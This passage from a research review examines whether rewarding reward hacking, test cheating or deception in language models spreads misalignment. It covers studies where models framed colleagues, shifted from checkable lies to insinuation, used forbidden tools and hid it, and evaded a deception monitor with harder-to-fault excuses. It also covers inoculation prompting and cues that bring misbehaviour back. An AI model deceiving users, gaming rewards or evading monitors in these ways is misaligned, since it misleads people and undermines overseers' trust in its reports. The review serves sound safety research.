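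Model size is a poor predictor of misalignment, although Golechha and colleagues suggest that larger models might show more of it. In their study, Olmo 32B scored higher overall than Olmo 7B in the prompted setting (6.4% against about 4%), but lower in the document setting (about 6% against 10–13%). Eshuijs and colleagues also found that the effect of size depended on the setting. Larger models were less likely to encourage harmful behaviour when playing a therapist (a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more likely to when acting as a general assistant asked for advice (+0.81). Kimi, the largest open model in the table, cheated frequently but did nothing worse.

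Hints are another possible explanation. A model trained on thousands of articles about reward hacking may treat it as a single kind of behaviour, perhaps one with a bad reputation, before it is ever rewarded for it, whereas a model that finds the same tricks unaided may learn only that certain commands produce high scores. Yudelson and Ivanov consider this possible, and it fits their near-zero results.

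Documents can't be necessary, though, because the prompted Olmo models had read none and still framed colleagues in 18% to 27% of trials. Describing the hacks in the prompt and forbidding them may have had a similar effect. Yudelson and Ivanov's notice also forbade hacking, but it came late, whereas the British prompt was there from the start. A fair test of hints would train the same model on the same tasks three times, once with documents, once with a prompt and once with neither. No row of the table comes from such a comparison. Golechha and colleagues came closest by training Olmo with each kind of hint, but they never trained it without one.

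Golechha and colleagues expect a greater variety of hacks to cause more misalignment. They reason that a model trained on only three can memorise each one, while a large variety should force it to learn a general habit of seeking reward, which might be linked to a bad character. Yudelson and Ivanov used much more variety and found less misalignment. They consider the possibility that a few fixed tricks encourage a model to see itself as a cheat, while many encourage it to collect techniques, but they admit that they proposed this explanation after seeing their results.

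The evidence doesn't settle the matter, because the studies also differ in models and hints. The number of areas of life the cheating touches may matter more than the number of hacks. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 became broadly misaligned only when the hacks went beyond code. Yudelson and Ivanov used many hacks, but almost all of them were in software, so by that measure their models had little more variety than Olmo did.

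A related possibility is that the evaluations were too different from the training tasks. Li and colleagues found that misalignment from imitation weakened as evaluations became less like the training data. This fits the low rates of misalignment in every open model on the open-ended questions, which look nothing like programming problems. It fits the scenario results less well, because Olmo framed colleagues after training only on code, while Yudelson and Ivanov's models did not.

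A narrower version of this explanation could still be right. Dubiński and colleagues found models that misbehaved only when prompts resembled the training data. Yudelson and Ivanov report no misalignment tests written in the style of their training prompts, so their models could have a hidden problem of this kind. This omission matters for real use because software agents often work with files and test scripts.

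Differences in the RL itself explain less. The drift penalty cannot explain why Yudelson and Ivanov found so little misalignment, because they did not use one, and the British runs without a penalty were, if anything, more misaligned than those with one. Too little training is a better explanation for Kimi, which was hard to tune and never learned to hack one of the task sets, but a weak one for GPT-OSS, which hacked reliably. Near the end of its run, however, GPT-OSS began to produce random text in a small fraction of answers. Yudelson and Ivanov discarded that part of the run, but accept that the settings that caused it may have affected earlier stages too.

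The method of selecting answers could also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues compare two. In one, the developer collects 160 answers to different prompts and trains on the ten best and ten worst, so a single rare, harmful answer can enter training if it scores well. In the other, which they use in their experiments, the model learns from differences among a handful of answers to the same prompt, so training can mostly strengthen only behavior the model already shows fairly often. Golechha and colleagues used a method related to the second and still found some misalignment, so this approach limits the problem but does not rule it out.

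Differences in grading are unlikely to explain the gap between 65% and zero, which is too wide for ordinary disagreement between graders. The two studies did use different AI graders, and AI graders are imprecise. Li and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.6 between their grader's scores and a human's. But Golechha and colleagues deliberately made their grader strict and still recorded the higher rates.

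Chance is harder to rule out, because the two Olmo 7B runs that framed the colleague in 65% and 39% of trials used the same data and rewards. With one or two runs for each model, a difference of ten or twenty points between studies may mean little. Published results may also be a biased sample. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post reports that several unpublished attempts to cause emergent misalignment by rewarding hacks failed, some before Anthropic's study. If so, the published results make the effect look more common than it is.

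In a separate comment on the same post, a reader suggests that newer models were trained on text about coding assistants that game tests without being malicious. As in the worked example with Bayes' rule, a model that has learned about such a character could explain its own hacking without concluding that it is generally deceptive. This explanation would fit Kimi, but the commenter thinks it unlikely for GPT-OSS. OpenAI researchers made a similar remark about one of their own models, which seemed to seek reward without taking on a villainous character.

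The results best fit an explanation that combines the model's earlier training with hints about the hacks. Wide misalignment appeared in models that had little earlier safety training and had also read about the hacks. It was faint or absent in finished models that discovered the hacks on their own. Both factors changed together across most of the table, so the data don't show which matters more.

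### How much of this is deception

Much of what these studies call misalignment has little to do with deception. The open-ended questions and the questions about alignment measure attitudes more than honesty. Disrupting a monitor is sabotage, which may not involve lying. The School of Reward Hacks tasks and the chess game measure readiness to cheat.

Framing a colleague is the exception, because it works only if someone comes to believe a false accusation. The Olmo models also changed most on this behavior. Taken at face value, this is the best evidence in the table that rewarding hacks can lead models to deceive people. But the grader looked for ill intent rather than false statements, and the result depends on one kind of scenario. The rate alone can't show whether a model frames a colleague because it has become more willing to lie, less concerned about harming people, or more concerned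 with protecting itself.

Neither study used a test designed to measure honesty, such as MASK, on which Hu and colleagues found lower scores after training by example. Neither reported how often the trained models lied to users in ordinary tasks with no score at stake, such as when a document fails to load. Petri's audits of GPT-OSS might have caught some of these lies, but they covered misconduct in general and didn't measure how often the model misreported its work. These experiments therefore tested general dishonesty less than other kinds of spread, though it matters most for the question of deception.

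The rewards did not require deception either, since a test script decided whether each answer passed. The Olmo models trained with a drift penalty wrote reasoning that would mislead anyone relying on it to learn how they had solved the problem. But no reward depended on a reader believing that reasoning, so the false account was a side effect of the training, like the coding model's message to its user.

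## Experiments that reward misleading another party

Unlike passing a coding test, winning a hidden-role game as a player with a secret identity usually requires the other players to reach a false conclusion. Rewarding a model for winning in that role therefore rewards functional deception in the strict sense.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained the small open model Qwen3-4B on social games that reward misleading other players. They aimed to teach it social skills, but also measured how its deception changed in the games and outside them.

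### Learning to hide from one opponent

Each game sets a majority against a hidden side of one or two players. In Werewolves, two werewolves secretly kill a player each night, and by day the villagers try to identify them and vote them out. In Undercover, two players hold a slightly different secret word from everyone else's (such as "lawn mower" instead of "vacuum cleaner") and have to pass as holders of the common word. In Insider, one player already knows the word that the group is trying to guess and must not be found out. The model trained on these three games, and He et al. kept Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon for testing. The test games also have hidden players: a spy who doesn't know the location everyone else knows in Spyfall, saboteurs on a team's missions in Resistance, and a player who has to give a clue to a word they haven't seen in Chameleon.

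The model first imitated the winning side's turns in 292 games played by stronger models. During the RL that followed, it played one seat, and its teammates were frozen copies of the imitation-trained model. The opposing team was always Gemma-3-27B, a much larger model. The reward depended on whether the model's side won, apart from a penalty for moves the game program couldn't read.

The table shows percentages at four points in training. The win rates combine all six games.

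| Measure | Untrained | After imitation | RL, 180 steps | RL, 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden side wins against Gemma | 45.8 | 51.9 | 74.4 | 63.9 |
| Hidden side wins against a new opponent | 26.7 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 35.6 |
| Majority side wins against Gemma | 26.1 | 44.4 | 61.1 | 66.4 |
| Majority side wins against a new opponent | 30.8 | 40.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 |
| Hidden side's speeches that frame a known innocent | 17 | 22 | 34 | 40 |
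| Hidden side's speeches that state a known falsehood | 20 | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| Assistant dialogues, truthful | 15.5 | 26.2 | 20.8 | 23.9 |
| Assistant dialogues, partial lie | 22.4 | 27.2 | 39.1 | 45.3 |
| Assistant dialogues, outright falsehood | 62.1 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 30.8 |

After 180 steps of RL, the model won 74.4% of its games on the hidden side against Gemma, up from 51.9% after imitation training. Against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not played against in training, it won 37.5% both before and after RL. The transfer ratio, which is the gain against Qwen divided by the gain against Gemma, is therefore zero. On the majority side, which has to find the liar, the win rate rose from 40.8% to 57.2% against Qwen and from 44.4% to 61.1% against Gemma, a ratio of about 0.98.

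Each win rate comes from 360 games, so the comparison could have missed a hidden-side gain of about seven points against the new opponent, but not a gain of 22 points. Progress against this opponent was possible, since imitation had already raised the hidden side's win rate against it by almost 11 points. The imitated games came from matches against nine models, whereas RL used only one opponent. That difference probably matters, although He and colleagues did not test training against several opponents.

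Whether a lie works depends on the listener, and the model had only needed to fool Gemma. It sometimes blended in by repeating what opponents had just said. Near-copies rose from 2% of the hidden side's speeches to 45% after 120 steps of RL, then fell to 3% by step 240. In one game of Chameleon, the model gave the same clue as an earlier player and repeated an accusation almost word for word, and the group voted out an innocent player. This works on opponents who take agreement as a sign of innocence, which a different model may not do. Finding a liar depends more on votes and contradictions, which look much the same whoever the liar is.

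The hidden side's skill carried over to new games as long as the opponent was still Gemma. After 180 steps, Resistance saboteurs won 52 of 60 games and sabotaged 98% of their missions, up from 64% after imitation. Chameleons won 58 of 60 games. After 60 more steps, saboteurs won only 27 games and chameleons 40, while results on the three training games kept improving. In a tournament of 17 games against nine other models, RL brought no significant gain in the bluffing games, where a general talent for deception might be expected to help.

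A flat win rate shows that the model's deception stopped working, but the model may still have been trying to deceive. A model that framed innocent players in every game and got caught each time would have the same win rate as one that had never learned to frame anybody. The published counts of speeches don't separate the two opponents, so only the skill is clearly confined to the training context, and the inclination to frame people may extend beyond it.

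### A way of deceiving that travelled

RL also led the model to accuse players it knew to be innocent more often and to tell fewer plain lies about facts of the game. Other players can check a false factual claim against the record of votes and deaths, but they can't disprove an insinuation like "Robert's consistent push for himself is very suspicious", which the model said of a loyal player in Resistance. The reward presumably favoured insinuation because checkable lies lost games more often.

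Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, assigned the labels used for these counts and was not shown which version of the player had produced each speech. He and colleagues kept a label only if its supporting quotation appeared word for word in the speech. They checked 16 of the framing and white-lie labels by hand and agreed with all of them. The count of falsehoods excludes Undercover, so the fall in plain lies applies only to the other five games. In Undercover, hidden players imitate descriptions of a word they don't hold, and they did this in half of their speeches after 180 steps.

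He and colleagues then gave the model 290 conversations from AI-LieDar, a test in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. In one conversation, a seller knows that a product has a faulty zipper. The conversations are not games, and no reward depends on the answers, so they test far transfer. Between the end of imitation and step 240 of RL, outright falsehoods fell from 46.6% of conversations to 30.8%, and partial lies (concealing or hedging) rose from 27.2% to 45.3%. The model misled people in about three quarters of the conversations at both points, but by step 240 more of its deception was hard to refute.

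One explanation is that in both the games and the conversations, the model has something to hide and must choose between lying outright and being evasive. A preference for evasion doesn't depend on who is listening, so it can carry over even when the tricks that fooled Gemma do not. This would fit the argument that reward strengthens concepts the network learned in pretraining, since evasion and lying are both common in human writing.

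But the experiment can't rule out other explanations. The model also trained on the majority side, where it learned to share information and cite evidence, which could have made it less inclined to state falsehoods. He and colleagues had no control copy trained on the majority side alone. The largest shift in the conversations came at step 240, when the model was deteriorating in unfamiliar games. One Chameleon at that stage said "I need to eat some cheese" before guessing its own clue. In the AI-LieDar conversations, the RL versions took no action on about 4% of turns, compared with 0.1% after imitation, and a judge might mistake some of this vagueness for concealment. But partial lies had already risen to 39.1% at step 180, when the model played the unfamiliar games best, so deterioration is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The figures come from one training run, and the same AI model,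 GPT-6-Luna, played the human and judged the answers.

### When winning is too vague a reward

He and colleagues' result should be interpreted with some caution because another team found win-or-loss reward much less effective. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained a model to play one seat in each of six such games, rewarding it with 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. The results were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at about 0.38. In Avalon, where a hidden team sabotages missions, the average reward rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

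Zhang, Zhai and colleagues explain that winning depends on too many things besides how well a model lies. A model can lie well and still lose, or lie badly and win because the other side blunders, so the reward often reinforces the wrong behavior. The experiment by He and colleagues may have avoided some of this noise by starting from a model that already played competently, and by playing each starting position eight times and comparing the outcomes. It also trained the model on three games at once. Nobody has varied these features separately, so it isn't clear which of them mattered.

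In a further Avalon experiment, the model played the same role in every game. Only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily, while the Minion, also on the hidden team, did not improve reliably. If the hidden team fails on the missions, the Assassin can still win by identifying Merlin, an opponent. The trained Assassin said less and less, often just agreeing briefly until the final guess. Reward for winning as a hidden player can therefore teach a model to keep quiet and read other players without making it a better liar.

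Zhang, Zhai and colleagues taught deception more directly by rewarding its effect. In One Night Werewolf, the model played a Minion, who knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf escapes. It chose an innocent player, and its reward depended on how many of the others voted for that player and spared the Werewolf. The rate of votes for the chosen player rose by 28.7% in DeepSeek-7B, 11.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 2.1% in Qwen3-4B, the same size of Qwen model that He and colleagues used. With DeepSeek, the Werewolf's side won 48% more often.

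The experiment by Zhang, Zhai and colleagues is as clear a case of functional deception as any in the literature, but they did not test whether the deception spread to other opponents or tasks. Their test with unfamiliar opponents used a model trained to play the good side in nine-player Werewolf, which won between 72% and 96% of its games against nine different models. This is consistent with the finding that skill at catching liars transfers well, but without an untrained model's results against the same opponents, it is hard to tell how much of the model's success came from training.

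### Raters who see only part of the work

Outside games, a model's reward often comes from a person or program that sees the finished answer and little of the work behind it. Lang and colleagues (2024) analysed when this favours deception. Let J be the true value of a way of behaving and J_obs the score that raters give it. The overestimate is then Δ = J_obs − J. If raters score a worse behaviour w at least as highly as the best behaviour b, then J(w) + Δ(w) is at least J(b) + Δ(b). Rearranging gives

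Δ(w) − Δ(b) ≥ J(b) − J(w)

A worse behaviour can therefore win only if raters overestimate its value by enough to make up the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest researcher's work is worth 0.6 and scores 0.6, while copying answers from a forbidden source is worth 0.1. Copying wins if raters overestimate its value by more than 0.5. Raters who see only a correct final answer might give it 1.0, an overestimate of 0.9.

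*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small open models, one version of Gemma and two of Qwen. In one task, the models searched for answers to factual questions, but could also use a forbidden tool that gave them the correct answers. In another, they played professionals who had made a mistake or were pursuing a hidden aim, and a user asked them about it. The third task was online shopping with two restricted tools.

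Li, Liu and colleagues write that RL for task success drove deception to nearly 100% in all three tasks, but their figures support this only for the forbidden tool. All three models used it in less than 1% of cases before RL and in 99.7% to 100% afterwards. In the role-playing task, deception rose from 88% to 93% in Gemma, but fell from 81% to 77% in the smaller Qwen and from 69% to 31% in the larger one, even though the reward rose steeply for all three. These rates vary considerably between samples, so the small changes mean little, but they show no general rise towards 100%.

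The inequality helps to explain the difference because it requires raters to overestimate the cheat, but doesn't require anyone to tell them a falsehood. A rater who never looks at the tool log will overestimate a copied answer even if the model says nothing false about it. After RL, the models presented an answer from the forbidden tool as the product of ordinary searching in only 5% to 15% of cases, up from about zero. So the reward taught the rule violation almost perfectly, but increased lying about it much less. The violation is closer to reward hacking on code than to the games, where a player who fools nobody usually loses.

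When a fixed monitor penalised deception in the same experiments, lying in the role-playing task fell at first and then rose sharply. The larger Qwen model ended up deceiving in 80% of cases, far more than after RL without a monitor. Some models began using excuses that were harder to fault. One that was earning secret commissions recommended expensive brands and said they were of higher quality. Others blamed an audit on unrelated causes, or admitted a deliberate act but called it an accident. He and colleagues saw a similar shift from refutable lies to insinuation in their games, where other players did the checking.

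Li, Liu and colleagues then trained the monitor alongside the model, which cut deception in the role-playing task to between 6% and 9%. Their main results cover each model only in the task it trained on, so they don't show whether a model that learned to use the forbidden tool would lie to a patient about a missing record, or whether honesty learned under a monitor would carry over to another task.

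### Earlier work on human approval

Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied whether human approval can teach models to mislead people. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward stands in for what human raters would approve. People had three to ten minutes to judge answers to questions about long passages and solutions to programming problems. Wen and colleagues report that RLHF made the models better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. When they instead rewarded models only for correct answers or working programs, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. For the questions, this was partly because the explanations weren't convincing. The comparison suggested that the persuasiveness came from rewarding approval.

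Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found major bugs in the code that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They do not question that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, which the inequality above also implies. Wen defends the original set-up as realistic, according to a comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online post about the dispute. Even if the original results hold, they concern how reward changes deception within a task and not whether it spreads, because the human judges assessed the same two kinds of task on which the models had trained.

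Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulation, and the models learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick them out and treat the others properly. This narrow deception is worrying because an evaluator who spoke to the model as an ordinary user would see nothing wrong. It would also be expected from contrast during training, as with the pigeons that met both rewarded and unrewarded periods, since a few users rewarded manipulation and most did not.

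That comparison between users covers only the training task, whereas Hu and colleagues' experiment with simulated therapy patients also included a separate test of deception.

### Rewarding honesty instead

If a reward for deception can spread beyond its training context, a reward for honesty might too. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reward based on what the listener ends up believing. A model playing a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house with five relevant features, such as a garage or a quiet street, and another model estimates the buyer's beliefs about each feature. The measure, called belief misalignment, is the number of false beliefs the buyer has at the end minus the number at the start, divided by the number of remarks the seller made. If a buyer starts with one false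 belief and has three after four remarks, the score is (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5.

This measure also detects a seller who misleads without saying anything false. Across four kinds of conversation, it correlated more strongly with human ratings of deception than a count of lies did (0.79 versus 0.61).

Abdulhai and colleagues then penalised belief misalignment during RL on the house-selling task. The misalignment score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary instruction-trained Llama 3 8B, which gives their headline reduction of 77.6%. However, the RL began from a version already trained on example conversations, which scored 0.37, so RL itself reduced the score by about 70%. The seller's average task score also fell, from 0.52 to 0.40, though with wide variation.

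The researchers tested the trained model on house-selling conversations with combinations of buyer preferences it had not seen. They did not report how it behaved in the other three tasks, which involved nutrition advice, charity appeals and bargaining over objects. They had already measured many other models on all of them, so testing whether honesty with house buyers carries over to patients or donors would have taken little extra work.

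The measurements before this RL give some indirect evidence that honesty doesn't carry over evenly across tasks. Ordinary instruction training, which should make a model helpful and honest in general, reduced belief misalignment in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by 70% in nutrition advice and 24% in charity appeals. In house-selling, it raised belief misalignment by 32% in the same model and by 235% in the 70-billion-parameter version. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that instruction training makes models better at pursuing a goal, and that deception helps a seller more than it helps a nutritionist. Alternatively, the models may have been too poor at selling before instruction training to mislead anybody.

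*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) added a small amount of data that rewarded beneficial traits to an otherwise realistic mixture of RL tasks. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, by an average of 9.1 percentage points, than a model trained with the same amount of computation but without that data. It improved on DeceptionBench and MASK, the honesty tests that Hu and colleagues used, and did less reward hacking on the tasks from School of Reward Hacks. The comparison with a matched model makes this the best evidence that good behaviour learned through reward can spread to distant tests. But the reward covered several traits at once, so the result doesn't show that rewarding honesty in one kind of conversation would be enough to produce this spread.

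Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, ran a smaller test with a training method other than RL. In their game, one of four players knows which of four rooms is deadly and can warn the others or stay silent. They tested an open model fine-tuned towards honest answers and away from dishonest ones, with deliberate disturbances that made the training harder. The model deceived the other players in about three of 49 games (6%), under a broad definition of deception that includes withholding a warning. The result suggests that honesty trained on answers can carry over to a game with several players, though it comes from a single model and game.

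Some honesty may depend on what a model expects to be rewarded for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes copies of a model trained on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership demands honesty, and others learned the reverse. The copies then faced a coding task that tempted them to break an explicit promise and another in which they could succeed only by reporting false numbers. Copies made early in RL behaved much the same whichever version they had learned. Copies made late in RL were far more willing to lie when they believed the grader rewarded finishing the task than when they believed it rewarded honesty, in which case they broke the promise only 9% of the time.

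The copies from late in training were dishonest in two different tasks, but how often depended on the reward they expected. Such a model could score well on an honesty test simply because it inferred that the test rewarded honesty, and then lie in a task where it expected a false report to be rewarded.

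## Experiments that try to confine the behaviour

A developer who finds bad examples in a model's training data can mix them with many good ones, follow them with good training, or add an instruction that permits the bad behaviour. Each remedy changes one feature of training, so how it succeeds or fails is evidence about what makes the behaviour spread. Dubiński and colleagues tried all three on models trained by example, mainly GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The remedies removed most or all of the misbehaviour on ordinary questions, but some of it came back when a question resembled the bad training data.

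### Burying bad examples among good ones

One experiment used a set of 6,000 recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and every other recipe was safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the total. Models trained on the recipes answered the eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues in two versions, the usual one and one that mentioned fish or the sea.

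With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. GPT-4.1's misalignment was less confined to fishing and maritime prompts. The main text reports a rate of zero on ordinary questions for every mixture, but the appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several such questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

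Another experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat in the training data. The cue was an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When the cue was present, the rate was 22.3% at 20% insecure code and 25.0% at 90%. The table gives the paired results for the remedies that do not use a fixed instruction.

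| Training | Model | Misaligned, ordinary questions | Cue | Misaligned, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | User is bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | Answer as a Python string | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | Answer as a Python string | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | Answer as a Python string | 25.0% |
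| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | Answer as a Python string | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | GPT-4o | About a tenth of the rate with the cue | Answer as a Python string | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | Classroom wording | 7.1% |

GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt evoked coding. Adding one part chat data to nine parts insecure code therefore cut the rate on ordinary prompts more than fiftyfold, but the rate on prompts with a coding cue less than threefold, though the cues in the two experiments may have differed. Other coding cues also brought out misaligned answers, and the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on bad security advice, the cue was a request to explain things as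 if to a complete beginner.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning shifts a model's behaviour everywhere and also ties it to features of the training prompts, such as a code template. Chat examples counter the general shift, because a model that had turned malicious everywhere would predict polite chat answers badly. They do little against the tie to code, because they contain hardly any code. In the invented example of the coding model, honest answers on tasks without test files had the same effect as the chat examples.

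Unlike in that example, the cue in the real models brought out harmful advice and extreme opinions on subjects unrelated to code. Without the cue, this misbehaviour was almost absent. The range of subjects makes sense if the cue selects a character, like the router that Marks and colleagues describe, since a malicious character would misbehave on any subject.

It is less clear how much of this behaviour was dishonesty. The models kept their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, but the test didn't include the cue, so it can't show whether the cue also made them less truthful.

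### Good training afterwards

Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 examples of good chat. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the cue, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, nearly all of them to two of the eight questions. The good examples therefore reduced the cued behaviour too, but more slowly. In DeepSeek, some cued misalignment remained after about 43,000 good examples.

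Much more misalignment remained in the RL experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. After models had learned to reward hack, the researchers gave them safety training on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the misalignment then disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent.

This resembles renewal in rats, where an extinguished response returns in the chamber where the animal first learned it. But the rats had repeatedly heard the tone without food, so they had direct evidence that it no longer signalled food. The good examples in these experiments were chat, which gave the models little or no evidence about how to behave in coding tasks, so their misbehaviour there is less surprising than renewal. The models also did things that their training had never included, whereas the rats returned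 to a response they had learned.

### Why relabelling an act changes what a model learns

Inoculation prompting leaves the bad answers in the data and changes the instructions. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, describe the procedure:

1. Take the training examples as they are, bad answers included.
2. Put an instruction in front of each one that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant."
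3. Fine-tune the model on these examples in the usual way.
4. Leave the instruction out when the model is in use.

When GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned with an instruction that asked for malice, it still learned to write insecure code but became far less misaligned in general. Tan and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning changes a model more when the answer it has to imitate was unlikely. The instruction makes a malicious answer likely from the start, so there is less pressure on the model to become malicious in general.

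The earlier invented formula shows how this could work. The chance of a bad answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and s starts at −4, which gives about 2%. Training continues until the chance is 95%, where s is about 2.9. Without an instruction, training has to add 6.9 points to s. If half of them go into a general tendency, s rises to about −0.5 in every other setting, and the model misbehaves there 37% of the time. If an instruction alone adds 6 points, s starts at 2, or 88%, and training has to add only 0.9. If half of that goes into the general tendency, the model misbehaves about 3% of the time once the instruction is gone.

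To test this explanation, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish. The model then answered in English, but in capitals. A placebo instruction about writing code, worded similarly but with no mention of flaws, did not protect against misalignment. They also taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, so an instruction can rely on something the model has only recently learned. A similar instruction for Alice, a character who spoke in capitals, worked less well.

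Inoculation can't work only by excusing the act, as a teacher's request excuses a student who writes insecure code, because the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" contains no excuse. In a comment on the online post *Inoculation prompting*, a member of one of the research projects recalls the original theory that the instruction would make cheating a form of obedience. The commenter now thinks that the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training creates no pressure to strengthen a cheating character.

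An experiment in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) supports this. The more strongly an instruction brought out a trait before training, the better it inoculated against the trait. In one case, the instruction brought out more of the trait than the data contained, and training then reduced the trait.

Inoculation resembles an effect in animals that psychologists call blocking. In the 1960s, Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise signalled a shock, then presented the noise and a light together before each shock. The rats learned little about the light, because the noise already predicted the shock. Likewise, the instruction in inoculation already accounts for the bad answer, so the model learns little about its own character from that answer.

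### What brings the behaviour back

An instruction that accounts for the behaviour during training can also trigger it later. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated eight copies of GPT-4.1 with the "malicious, evil" instruction while training them on insecure code. Some harmless instructions, such as one telling the model it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI", then made the copies misaligned. These instructions had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

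Another dataset mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 specially formatted questions whose answers fitted Hitler's biography. Models trained on it without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question had that format. The inoculating instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". It suppressed the persona in nine of ten training runs when no instruction was present. When the instruction was present, the inoculated models called themselves Hitler almost every time.

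Telling these models never to adopt unexpected characters could also bring the persona back. The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so at rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the training run. However, it also raised the rate in models without inoculation, from 31% to 69%. When the inoculating instruction was instead about answering as a well-known person of the 20th century, only that instruction and close paraphrases of it brought the persona back.

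*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid such accidents by using an invented word that occurs nowhere else. The attempt didn't fully succeed, because prompts that resembled the training instruction, including one that put the model "in quarantine mode", still raised misalignment. Negating the instruction often didn't stop the behaviour, which suggests that the model responded more to the word than to the meaning of the sentence.

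*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to predict which prompts will bring the behaviour back. The behaviour returned most strongly under prompts that put the network in an internal state close to the one it had during training. This closeness predicted the return better than similarity of wording or meaning did, as Shepard's law would suggest. The result is a correlation, though, and comes from two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

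Some of the protection may come from the model tying what it learns to whatever sentence is always present, rather than from inoculation. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested this with irrelevant instructions, such as a fact about the planet Venus. Some of these also suppressed traits, though in the experiment with Spanish and capitals the irrelevant instructions made both traits spread more. When Riché and Warncke rephrased the inoculating instruction in thousands of ways, so that no fixed sentence could serve as a cue, the protection often weakened, and for insecure code it disappeared.

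Those experiments used fairly weak models and one training run per result. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculating instructions cut misalignment in three small models from about 7% to below 0.5% and worked better than placebos. Some protection remained even when the instruction was present at test time. So inoculation seems to reduce the misalignment a model learns as well as hide some of it, and the balance between the two varies across experiments.

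### Inoculation when the model writes its own answers

All this evidence comes from training on example answers, often written by another model, whereas under RL a model learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues approximated RL by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on confident wrong answers to trivia questions. The instruction asked for obviously incorrect answers to trivia and truthful, helpful answers to everything else.

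Before training, this instruction caused almost no misalignment. Afterwards, it caused misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when Qwen had written the training answers and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. The model trained on its own answers also behaved well under similar but harmless instructions. Training the model to lie therefore led to broader misbehaviour even when the instruction told it to be truthful about everything else. A similar experiment with DeepSeek suggests that including the reasoning behind each answer also helps, since it lowered the rate of misaligned answers under the training instruction from 18.4% to 3.1%.

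Arun Jose and Julian Stastny tested inoculation with actual RL in *Shallow Beliefs*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before any test ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs, and its instructions described both tricks. A control version of the task left no way to cheat. They ran each condition four or five times.

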